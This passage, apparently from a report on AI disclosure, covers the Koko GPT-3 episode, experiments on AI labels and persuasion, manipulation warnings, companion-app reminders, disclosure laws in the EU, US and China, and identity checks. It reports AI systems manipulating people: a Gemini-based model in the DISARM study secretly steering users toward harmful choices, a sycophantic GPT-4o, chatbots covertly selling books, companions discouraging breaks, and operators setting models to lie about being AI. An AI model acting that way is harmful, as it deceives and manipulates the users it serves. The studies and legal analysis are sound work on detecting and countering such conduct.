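Because nobody else watches a private conversation, the user has to protect herself, and the cheapest way to help her is to tell her that she is talking to an AI. The American consumer group Public Citizen made an early case for concern in *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023). It warned that systems which talk like people can manipulate customers, and can isolate users by taking on social roles that people ordinarily fill. As a protection, disclosure rests on three premises:

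1. The person would decide differently if she knew that her partner was an AI.
2. A notice gives her this knowledge when she needs it.
3. Having the knowledge changes what she does.

Whether the first premise is true depends on the role. Most job applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer, while most of Wenger's participants wanted empathy from a person. The argument also fails at different points for the four kinds of not knowing.

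| Situation | What "this is an AI" adds | Where the argument is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed AI | The fact she lacks | A fraudster will not give the notice |
| Hidden AI assistance | Nothing true, since a person holds the role; she needs to hear which words came from an AI | Only the person hiding the help can tell her |
| Lapsed awareness | A reminder of something she knows | The thought may fade again within minutes |
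| Hidden purpose | Nothing | She would decide differently if she knew the purpose, which the notice leaves out |

Disclosure can also be defended without any of these premises. A man who would have confided in the AI even if he had known what it was can still object that somebody else decided what he was allowed to know. His objection holds whatever experiments on persuasion show about whether disclosure protects him.

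### Koko's peer-support messages

Some people hide their use of AI because they want to help. Koko is a nonprofit service where people ask strangers for emotional support and offer it to others. On 6 January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced in a Twitter thread, *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*, that Koko had used OpenAI's GPT-3 to compose about 30,000 messages under human supervision. According to Gizmodo, helpers could edit, send or reject each draft.

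Morris reported that these messages were rated significantly higher than those people wrote alone, and that response times halved to well under a minute. Koko still withdrew the feature quickly. Morris explained that once people learned a machine had helped to write the messages, "it didn't work", because simulated empathy felt empty and the machine had made no real effort for them. Research cited in *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026) similarly found that artificial empathy convinces people until they learn its source. But according to Lethbridge (2023), in *Stephen: Mental health support app used AI to counsel patients*, Morris later clarified that his remark had referred to himself and his team. If so, his account doesn't show that learning the truth put off any recipients.

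Critics called the experiment deeply unethical because Koko had not obtained informed consent, as Edwards reported in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*. Morris believed that it was exempt from informed consent rules, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Mental health startup criticized for AI use*. He later said that users had known and consented, but that neither was necessary because they had signed the standard user agreement (*Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*). But Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* found no sign that users had received any notice beforehand.

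If Koko's users knew that AI had helped write the messages, they rated those messages highly anyway, and Koko had no reason to hide anything. If they didn't know, signing a general user agreement is poor evidence that they had accepted a machine's words in place of a stranger's sympathy. Morris gives no comparison between recipients who knew and those who didn't, so his figures don't show how much disclosure would have lowered the ratings. The ratings also exclude drafts that the helpers disliked and filtered out, and a high rating for a message doesn't mean that its reader got better.

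### A concealed counsellor who is better than anyone available

A thought experiment sets these uncertainties aside. Nora lives in a remote town where the waiting list for counselling is eight months long. The clinic gives her a text counsellor called Ruth, a language model that is better than any human counsellor Nora could reach. Nora has said she would never confide in a machine. After ten weeks with Ruth, she is sleeping properly again. May the clinic leave her unaware that Ruth is an AI?

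The welfare argument is that Nora is better off, and that telling her would take away something that works. But the gain from concealment is smaller than it looks, because the fair comparison is with Ruth openly labelled as an AI, not with no Ruth at all. Suppose that 100 people like Nora each improve by 6 points on some scale if they think Ruth is human. If the clinic tells them, 70 stay and improve by 5 points, and 30 leave and improve by 2 while they wait. The totals are 600 points with concealment and (70 × 5) + (30 × 2) = 410 with disclosure. But if 20 of the 100 later find out and each loses 10 points, the concealed total falls to 400. These numbers are invented, and different ones would favour concealment, so a clinic that relies on the welfare argument has to estimate how many clients will find out and how badly they will take it. The people in the Therabot trial knew they were using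 a chatbot and still improved, so the benefit of concealment may be modest.

Nora's consent is a separate matter. She set a condition about whom she would confide in, and the clinic can keep her as a client only by making her believe it has met that condition. Hospitals don't have to tell patients every detail of their treatment, such as who made the scanner, but Nora made this detail a condition. The clinic may be right about what is good for her, but it has no authority to overrule her on whom she confides in.

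The third argument is that a clinic that conceals an AI counsellor can harm human counsellors elsewhere. Clients can't reliably recognise an AI's replies, so if it becomes known that one counsellor in ten on such services is secretly an AI, every client has to allow for a 10% chance that hers is. That suspicion makes replies seem less empathetic, even when an honest human counsellor wrote them. At present most people hardly suspect AI at all, as Zhu and Molnar found with emails, so a clinic that conceals one benefits from trust that other people have earned.

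A clinic could avoid most of these objections by asking clients in advance whether they would accept not knowing if their counsellor is a human or an AI. Patients in drug trials similarly agree not to know whether they are getting the drug or a placebo. Nora would refuse, and the clinic would have to respect that. Clients who agreed might still sometimes wonder whether Ruth is an AI, which would reduce the benefit somewhat.

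Not telling people they are talking to an AI is easiest to defend for a few minutes in an emergency. If someone standing on a bridge is texting a crisis line, telling them unprompted that a machine is replying could be dangerous. This justifies delaying the disclosure until the person is safe, but not omitting it.

### Whether a label makes an AI less persuasive

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment on policy messages in which some readers saw no label. Of these, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so it gave many of them new information. Yet opinions moved by almost the same amount with the label as without it, with a difference of 0.11 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). This is evidence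 against the premise that people act differently when they know they are dealing with an AI, at least for short written arguments about policies on which few people have firm views. Older participants were an exception and responded about three points less favourably to the AI label than to a human one.

Earlier studies conflict on whether people are less influenced by something labelled as AI. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) includes an experiment in which participants judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human. In another, people thought an AI adviser less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. The results may differ because some researchers ask people how persuasive a text is, while others measure whether it changes their minds.

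In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice, while another saw a card before the chat and a banner during it saying that the content was AI-generated. The group without the label moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position, and the group with it moved 13.1. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warm or manipulative the chatbot seemed.

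Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it. But 98% to 99% of participants in every group, with or without a label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and nearly 30% of the unlabelled group remembered a label they had not been shown. The experiment therefore shows that a label does little for people who already know they are talking to an AI, and it doesn't test concealed AI. Better evidence on concealed AI comes from Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, in which people felt less close to their partner when told it was an AI.

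### Telling people what the AI is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group got the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method, and the order to conceal its goal. Their views moved by only 6.3 points, about half as much. They also argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative, and wanted harsher penalties for the campaign. The estimated effect went in the same direction for all 60 policies.

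This notice reveals a hidden purpose, but a smaller change of opinion isn't always better. The chatbot presented facts and evidence, so some participants may have discounted good arguments because they knew who wanted them to agree. A health service that openly uses a chatbot to encourage vaccination could also see the chatbot's effect halved. The notice included several pieces of information at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Outside an experiment, the notice's accuracy would depend on the honesty of the operator who wrote it.

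Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tried pointing out manipulation as it happened. They had 488 Americans ask an AI for advice on an everyday question. The AI, based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, secretly steered them towards something harmful, such as riskier decisions for someone who had asked about managing money. For 238 of them, the researchers added an interface called DISARM:

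1. After the AI's third reply, a notice said that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in its latest reply: emotional, cognitive or social.
2. From then on, a small tag marked every reply that used a manipulative tactic.
3. A user who clicked on a reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the aim it might serve.
4. A summary, which she could open at any time, counted the tactics and hidden aims so far.

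People without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the AI's aim on a 100-point scale, while people with it moved 3.3 points, which is 78% less. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 8 to 16 points, so the effect is likely to be substantial.

DISARM also lowered trust. On a seven-point scale, people with it rated the AI's good intentions at 3.5 on average, compared with 5.0 for people without it, which seems appropriate because the AI was trying to mislead them. Trust in AI assistants in general fell in both groups, but Smith and colleagues took the second measurement after telling everyone about the hidden aim, so the interface alone can't explain the fall. The fall was clearly larger with DISARM on only one of four questions, which asked whether AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind. Agreement fell from 4.61 to 4.18 with the interface and from 4.60 to 4.54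 without it. That small drop is worth accepting if it helps people resist a manipulative adviser, but it is harmful if it makes someone ignore an honest one.

The main obstacle to using DISARM is that it needs the manipulator's cooperation. The AI chose its tactic and aim before writing each reply, and the interface read that plan. A company that hides its chatbot's purpose will not publish the plan, and neither will a fraudster. Smith and colleagues also tried a language model that saw only the text, but it agreed with two human annotators barely more often than chance. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other. The 78% may also make the interface look somewhat more effective than it is, because the AI had instructions to back off when a user resisted. People who saw the warnings and objected may then have faced less pressure.

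General warnings did much worse in an experiment on flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. Banners warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less, but did not reliably make them less sure that they were in the right or more willing to apologise. The confidence intervals do not rule out a small benefit, a reduction of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation in how right people felt.

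The warnings also left people feeling just as understood and cared for, and flattery may work through those feelings. Another possible reason for the difference from DISARM is that the banner described what the chatbot "may" do, whereas DISARM pointed to the sentence where the AI was doing it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' general warnings about biased writing assistants also failed. Nobody has compared general and specific warnings about the same AI, so this remains a guess.

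Hidden selling is also hard to counter. In the shopping experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a book with a chatbot's help. Only 22.3% of those whose chatbot was trying to sell them particular books noticed any bias. The researchers concluded that labels like those on sponsored search results are not enough. Telling participants afterwards what the chatbot had been doing also had little effect, since most still kept their book, though some may simply have liked it.

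### Reminders for people who are already attached

Several American laws now require companion apps to repeat that the companion isn't human, in New York at least every three hours. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, argued in an opinion paper in February 2026 that such reminders may fail or even do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument:

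1. People who are attached to a chatbot already know that it isn't human, and knowing this has not prevented the attachment.
2. Many confide in it because it isn't human and so will not judge them or gossip.
3. Confiding makes people feel closer.
4. A reminder could therefore deepen the attachment it is meant to prevent, or make an isolated person feel more alone.

Some evidence supports the steps separately. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations with an AI deepened attachment to it. In the survey *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026), people who saw an AI as both clearly non-human and similar in structure to themselves had about eleven times the odds of confiding deeply in it. But confiding in the AI may have led people to see it as similar, and the result doesn't isolate the effect of seeing it as non-human.

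In Higley (2026), *Ask the expert*, Campos-Castillo says her gravest concern is that telling a vulnerable person that her only companion can't be reached in this reality might encourage her to end her life. One young person who died by suicide had written in a final message about wanting to join the chatbot. The message shows that such a wish can exist, but not that a reminder prompted it.

The argument that reminders are both uninformative and harmful relies on different assumptions about what the user has in mind. If she is fully aware that her companion is an AI, a reminder tells her nothing, and it is unclear why it would make her confide more. If her awareness has lapsed, a reminder can hurt her, but it also does what the law intends. The wording and timing may decide which effect is larger. A reminder that the companion cannot feel anything, sent in the middle of a conversation about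 a bereavement, is crueller than a plain label beside its name. The claim that reminders protect attached users is no better established than the claim that they harm them. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't reject all reminders, and they ask for research on when to send or pause them.

Reminders may also do little to help people who lose sight of the fact that they are talking to an AI. Writers for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute, suspect that even a well-designed warning may not override people's deep tendency to treat a talking machine as a person.

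### When to give the notice

| Time of the notice | Whom it can help | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the start | Someone who would have taken the AI for a person | She may no longer have it in mind when she confides |
| At intervals | Someone whose awareness has lapsed | She learns to ignore it, or it distresses her |
| On request | Someone who already suspects | Few people ask, and the AI may lie |
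| At a risky request | Someone about to send money, install a program or stop a medicine | Somebody has to recognise the risk in time |

A notice at the start does the most for consent because it lets people decide whether to begin. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends such a notice as a basic safeguard, together with permanent signs such as an artificial-looking picture or a voice that doesn't quite match human speech. A permanent sign could serve some of the purpose of a reminder without interrupting the conversation. Whether people see periodic reminders depends on how the app counts time. If the clock restarts with each conversation, a girl who talks to her companion for forty minutes every night will never see a reminder that appears every three hours.

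Having an AI disclose what it is only when asked spares users reminders they don't want, and an honest operator gives up almost nothing by doing it. But it helps only people who think of asking, and an operator can set a model to lie, as researchers found in the WhatsApp experiment. A promise to answer truthfully is therefore useful only if the operator can't override it.

A notice shown when the AI makes a risky request comes closest to the moment when people need to know it is an AI, but this timing has the least direct evidence. DISARM showed its first notice after the third reply, whatever the AI was asking for. While designing it, Smith and colleagues watched 12 people use an early version. The participants rarely used a detailed panel kept open beside the chat, but they did read the short tags under the messages. They also thought repeated warnings could become a burden, and the first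 warning sometimes appeared before they had finished reading the reply it was about. These findings suggest keeping interruptions rare and saving them for requests that could do serious damage.

The chat service may not be the best place to catch a scammer's request for money, since the safety filters tested in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* identified none of the romance scams. A bank can see a large transfer to a new account without reading any messages. It could ask whether the customer has met the person who suggested the investment, which would be useful whether the messages came from an AI, a trafficked worker or both.

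## What the law requires and how identity can be checked

A bank can question a transfer without any new law, but users will get most other warnings only if someone has a duty to give them. Lawmakers in Europe, the United States and China now require many AI companies to tell people they are dealing with an AI. Some have also barred chatbots from posing as health professionals or limited how AI companions may treat children.

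### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Under Article 50, the *provider* of an AI system that interacts directly with people must design it to inform them that it is an AI. The provider is the company or person that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The notice must come no later than the first interaction, and a line in the terms of use is not enough. *Deployers*, who use AI systems in their work, have separate duties to label deepfakes and some published text.

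Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, delayed key parts of the AI Act, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, but did not change the notice requirement for chatbots. Only the duty to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content got a grace period, which lasts until 2 December and covers only systems already on the market, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

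A provider may leave out the notice if it is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a help desk chatbot does not. The Commission does not accept general awareness of chatbots as a reason to omit the notice, because people may know that chatbots exist without recognising one. This strict reading is consistent with the experiments in which people could hardly tell an AI's text from a person's. But the guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission (2026) approved only a draft in July, to be formally adopted once the translations were ready.

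The Commission thinks AI companions will probably need to remind users periodically that they are talking to an AI. It also expects any system to disclose that it is an AI when someone asks, and it expects AI agents to identify the person they are acting for. If an agent negotiates the price of a used car, the seller should learn who the buyer is, but not the most the buyer would pay.

Article 50 requires the notice only when people interact with the AI directly. If Laura Bennett, the recruiter in the earlier example, properly reviews each AI-drafted email and sends it herself, the candidate has no right to a notice. This exception does not apply if she had the chance to read the emails but did not.

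Providers also do not have to give the notice for systems that the law authorises for detecting crime, such as an AI undercover agent, or for systems built solely for research, such as one used to test whether people can recognise an AI by its speech. Private individuals have no duties as deployers, so a woman who lets an AI agent answer her friend breaks no rule in the AI Act. However, the agent's provider should have designed it to identify itself to the friend as an AI.

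### American laws on bots and companions

California has had a law on undisclosed bots since July 2019, but it covers little of what AI does in trusted roles. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it illegal to mislead people about a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about a message's content and so sell them something or influence their vote. An AI that poses as a friend only to keep someone talking would probably fall outside it. The law also exempts online platforms, according to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). A bill to amend the law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

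California's companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. The operator must tell adults that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. Someone who complains about a missing notice in California has to show that the chatbot was misleading, whereas in Europe the provider has to show that the AI is obvious. If an app describes its characters as AI when users sign up, its operator can argue that no reasonable adult would be misled later.

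The California law also requires every operator to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It is less clear which products count as companions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that this uncertainty is greatest for general-purpose chatbots, the kind most people in Kirk and colleagues' survey used for companionship.

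New York's companion law requires operators to tell users, adults as well as children, that they are talking to an AI, whether or not anyone would be misled. Operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though they need not do so more than once a day, and must repeat it at least every three hours while the interaction continues. They must also have a procedure for users at risk of suicide.

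California went much further in protecting children in September 2026 with Adam's Law, which replaces the earlier rules for minors. The law is named after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from telling a child that it is human or has emotions, discouraging breaks, flattering the child excessively or presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. By default, they must also limit a child to one hour at a time and two hours a day.

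Several of these bans apply even when a child knows that the companion is an AI. They would cover some of the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found, and an operator could not defend those tactics by saying that the companion was labeled as an AI. Adam's Law gives adults no such protection unless the operator chooses to treat all users as children. Otherwise, the operator must determine each user's age, which may require adults to reveal more about themselves.

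### Chatbots that claim to be therapists

Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over its fictional psychiatrist under a medical licensing law that is much older than chatbots. Jordan Cohen, a healthcare lawyer interviewed by TechTarget, expects other states to bring similar cases if Pennsylvania wins, since many have decades-old licensing laws. But these laws protect particular professions and titles. "Therapy is not a legally protected term," Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association said in KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist*. The article found about 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's App Store, whose small print often said they could not diagnose or treat disease.

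Illinois, Nevada and California have passed laws to close this gap. Nevada bans apps from calling themselves mental health professionals. California bans AI companies from using titles or phrases that falsely imply a licensed health professional is providing the care.

Illinois also regulates how human therapists use AI. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, and they may not let an AI communicate with clients therapeutically or make therapeutic decisions on its own. They may use AI for paperwork, but need the client's written consent if it records or transcribes a session. The act exempts peer support, so it would probably not cover a service like Koko.

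### China's rules

China's rules on human-like AI interaction services have applied since 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 required providers to tell users prominently that they were dealing with an AI, remind them of this when they showed signs of dependence, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. It also required emotional companions to offer an easy way out and barred them from obstructing a user who wanted to leave. That last provision covered the same behaviour as Adam's Law, but applied to adults too.

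### Penalties and enforcement

| Law | Applies from | Who can act on a violation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Mainly national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) |
| California, bots | 1 July 2019 | Public prosecutors | None of its own; up to $2,500 per violation under the law on unfair competition |
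| California, companions | 1 January 2026 | Anyone injured by the violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York, companions | 5 November 2025 | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California, Adam's Law | 1 January 2027, mostly 1 July 2027 | Public prosecutors; for some duties, children who suffer harm | Up to $5,000 per child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional; damages in private suits |
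| Illinois, therapy | August 2025 | State licensing department | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| China, human-like services | 15 July 2026 | Government regulators | In the draft, warnings and orders to correct or suspend the service |

Pennsylvania's case is the most prominent attempt so far to enforce the law against an AI in a trusted role, but it is not based on a disclosure law. The state called it the first action of its kind announced by an American governor. Article 50 has applied only since August, so it is too early to judge it by its enforcement. Private suits under California's companion law require an injury caused by the violation, and users who never learn that a friend was an AI will not sue.

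### Five cases

| Case | European Union | United States | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot claims a health licence | Provider must disclose the AI | Licensing laws; specific bans in some states | "Therapy" offered without a protected title, in states with no specific ban |
| Therapist secretly uses ChatGPT | No notice under Article 50 if the therapist reviews and sends the words | Illinois restricts the use; privacy law may apply | Secret use without identifying details, in many places |
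| Companion app | Notice, probably with reminders | Notice in New York; in California, depends on age and likely confusion | Much of the design that keeps adults talking |
| Fake recruiter | Fraud law; notice duty if an AI writes directly | Fraud law; bot law if it is selling something | Little on paper, but the offender ignores it |
| Undisclosed co-writer | No label for a novel; label for some AI-generated audio | No general duty to tell the audience | Most hidden help with words and melodies |

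The clearest gap in the law concerns human professionals who use AI. A California law requires a disclaimer on AI-written messages from clinics but, like Article 50, makes an exception for human review, in this case by a licensed provider who has read the message. The exception makes sense if the purpose is to catch medical mistakes, but the woman whose therapist wrote to her about her dog wasn't complaining about a medical mistake. Even in Illinois, a court might have to decide whether a therapist who picks from ChatGPT's suggestions is letting it communicate with the client or using it as a tool.

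Readers of a novel have even less protection, because deployers in Europe must label AI-generated text only if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Even then, they don't need a label if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. For music, the labelling requirement depends on what the AI made. The European Commission lists AI-generated music that resembles an existing artist's style as an example of an artistic deepfake, which needs a label that does not spoil the enjoyment of the work. A singer who records an AI-written melody in her own voice probably has nothing to label, because the AI did not generate the recording.

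People who write with an AI tool may not learn of its hidden purpose either. The Commission lists text autocompletion among the systems that do not interact directly with people, so Article 50 does not require a notice for a tool like the one Jakesch and colleagues tested. A notice would hardly have helped their participants, who knew they were using an AI. Article 5 bans manipulative and deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's decisions, but only where these cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An AI adviser that favours its sponsor's slightly worse product might not cause that much harm.

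### Why the notice does not stop criminals

A fine for a missing label is unlikely to deter a fake recruiter who is already risking prison for fraud. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* cites an estimate that puts the chance of being caught at 0.05%. At that rate, even if a court could impose the maximum European fine of €15 million on a romance-baiting scammer and collect all of it, the expected cost to him would be 0.0005 × €15 million = €7,500, which he could recover from one victim.

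The duty to disclose also tends to fall on the wrong person. If a fraudster builds his own chat system on a language model and puts it into service, he may be the provider who has to design the notice. Article 50 does not explicitly cover the underlying model, and the Commission only encourages developers of such models to add safeguards. If he instead pastes a chatbot's replies into WhatsApp by hand, there may be no duty to disclose, because a human is sending the messages.

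Labels could make some frauds easier. If every honest company labels its AI, people may start to assume that an unlabelled account belongs to a person. Nobody has shown that this happens with chat partners, but the possibility is a reason to teach people that an unlabelled account may still be an AI.

### What identity checks prove

Because criminals do not label their AIs, people sometimes need to check whom they are dealing with.

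| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling back on an independently found number | Someone at the right organisation confirms the request | Whether that person is honest or has been deceived too | A few minutes; awkward with a superior |
| Searching a licence register | Someone with that name and number holds a licence | Whether the licence holder is the one writing | A few minutes |
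| Confirming a recruiter with the employer | The employer knows the recruiter and the vacancy | Whether an AI writes the recruiter's messages | Perhaps a day's delay |
| Second approval for a payment | Two people accepted it | Whether the same lie convinced both | Staff time and delay |
| Signed content credentials | The holder of a key signed this file, and nobody has changed it since | Whether its contents are true | Suitable software; may reveal the author, device or place |
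| Proof of personhood | A person registered, and only once | Who the person is and what wrote the words | Enrolment, often with an identity document or body scan |

The number for a callback can come from an old contract, a bank card or the organisation's own website, but not from the suspicious message. The call should then reach the real person or organisation instead of the impostor, so a cloned voice doesn't help. The method can still fail if the impostor has taken over the real person's phone number, or if an employee confirms the request without looking into it. The check can also come too late, as it did when the Arup employee contacted head office only after he had sent the money.

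Checking a licence register would have exposed Emilie, whose number was invalid. But many registers are public, so an impostor could copy a real psychologist's name and number. The client also needs to ring the practice, using contact details she has found herself, and ask whether the psychologist is treating her online. Similarly, Sally's fake recruiter used a real vacancy and a real person's name, so a search for either would have reassured her. She would have had to contact the real person through the company and ask whether they were in touch with her.

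A second approval helps most when the two people check separately. If a fraudster has a 10% chance of deceiving each person and the two chances are independent, the chance of deceiving both is 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. If both people sit in the same deepfake meeting, that chance could be close to 10%. A company can reduce this risk by having the second person call the supposed sender without consulting the first.

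### Signed content credentials

Content credentials attach a signed record of origin to a picture, recording or document. The best-known standard comes from C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. A camera or program computes a hash of the file m, a short string of characters H(m) that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. It signs the hash and a record of how the file came about with a private key, which only the signer should have.
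3. The recipient's software uses the matching public key to check the signature, then computes the hash again and compares the two.
4. A certificate links the public key to a company, person or device.

If someone changes one pixel, H(m) changes and the check fails. A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since it was signed, but its contents could have been false from the start. Someone can point a signing camera at a screen showing a deepfake, or sign a letter that ChatGPT wrote. AI image generators can also sign their pictures and label them as AI-made. But many programs remove the credentials when people upload or copy a file, and most genuine files never had any, so missing credentials are only weak evidence that a file is fake.

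### Proof of personhood

Proof-of-personhood schemes aim to show a website that a distinct human registered an account without revealing who it was. In one design, an issuer first checks that an applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, does this by scanning people's irises. The user's phone then keeps a secret number, s, and derives a different pseudonym for each website:

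pseudonym = H(s, website)

The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that s belongs to someone on the issuer's list without revealing s or who that person is. A second account on the same site would have the same pseudonym, so the site can refuse it. Two sites cannot match their pseudonyms to find out that they share a user.

The design can protect privacy after enrolment, but enrolment itself involves sensitive data. If iris data is stolen, people cannot change their irises as they would a password. In 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered World to temporarily stop collecting iris data in the country. Anyone who cannot or will not enrol may lose access to services that require it. The scheme also relies on the issuer not to create credentials for people who do not exist.

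People can sell or rent their credentials too. If a personhood credential cost the same $70 to $100 as the identities that scam workers already buy, giving a million personas one each would cost $70 million to $100 million. That would add only 9% to 13% to the $767 million a year estimated earlier for running a million AI relationships, although buying so many credentials would probably push up the price. If one account can talk to 100 people, the operator needs only 10,000 credentials, for $700,000 to $1 million. Websites would therefore also have to limit how many strangers each account can contact.

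The European Commission suggests that AI agents could prove what they are by carrying a signed credential in one of the EU's digital identity wallets. The credential would show whom the agent acts for and what it has permission to do. This would help people dealing with an honest company's agent, but a fraudster's agent can still show no credential and claim to be a person.

### When the person is real and the words are not

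A person can pass all of these checks while an AI writes their words. The therapist in Los Angeles who typed his client's remarks into ChatGPT was who he claimed to be. A callback would have reached him, and he could have signed every message with his own key. Identity checks connect a person to a name, an account or a file, but they don't show how that person arrived at their answers.

To check whether a therapist uses AI to decide what to tell a client, somebody would have to watch him work, for example by recording his screen and keystrokes. That would expose the client's secrets to another company, and he could still read from a second device. Meeting in person makes it harder for him to consult an AI during the session, but not to prepare with one beforehand. A client can ask her therapist whether he uses AI this way and request the answer in writing. She still has to take his word for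 it, but a licensed therapist who lies may have to answer to his licensing board.
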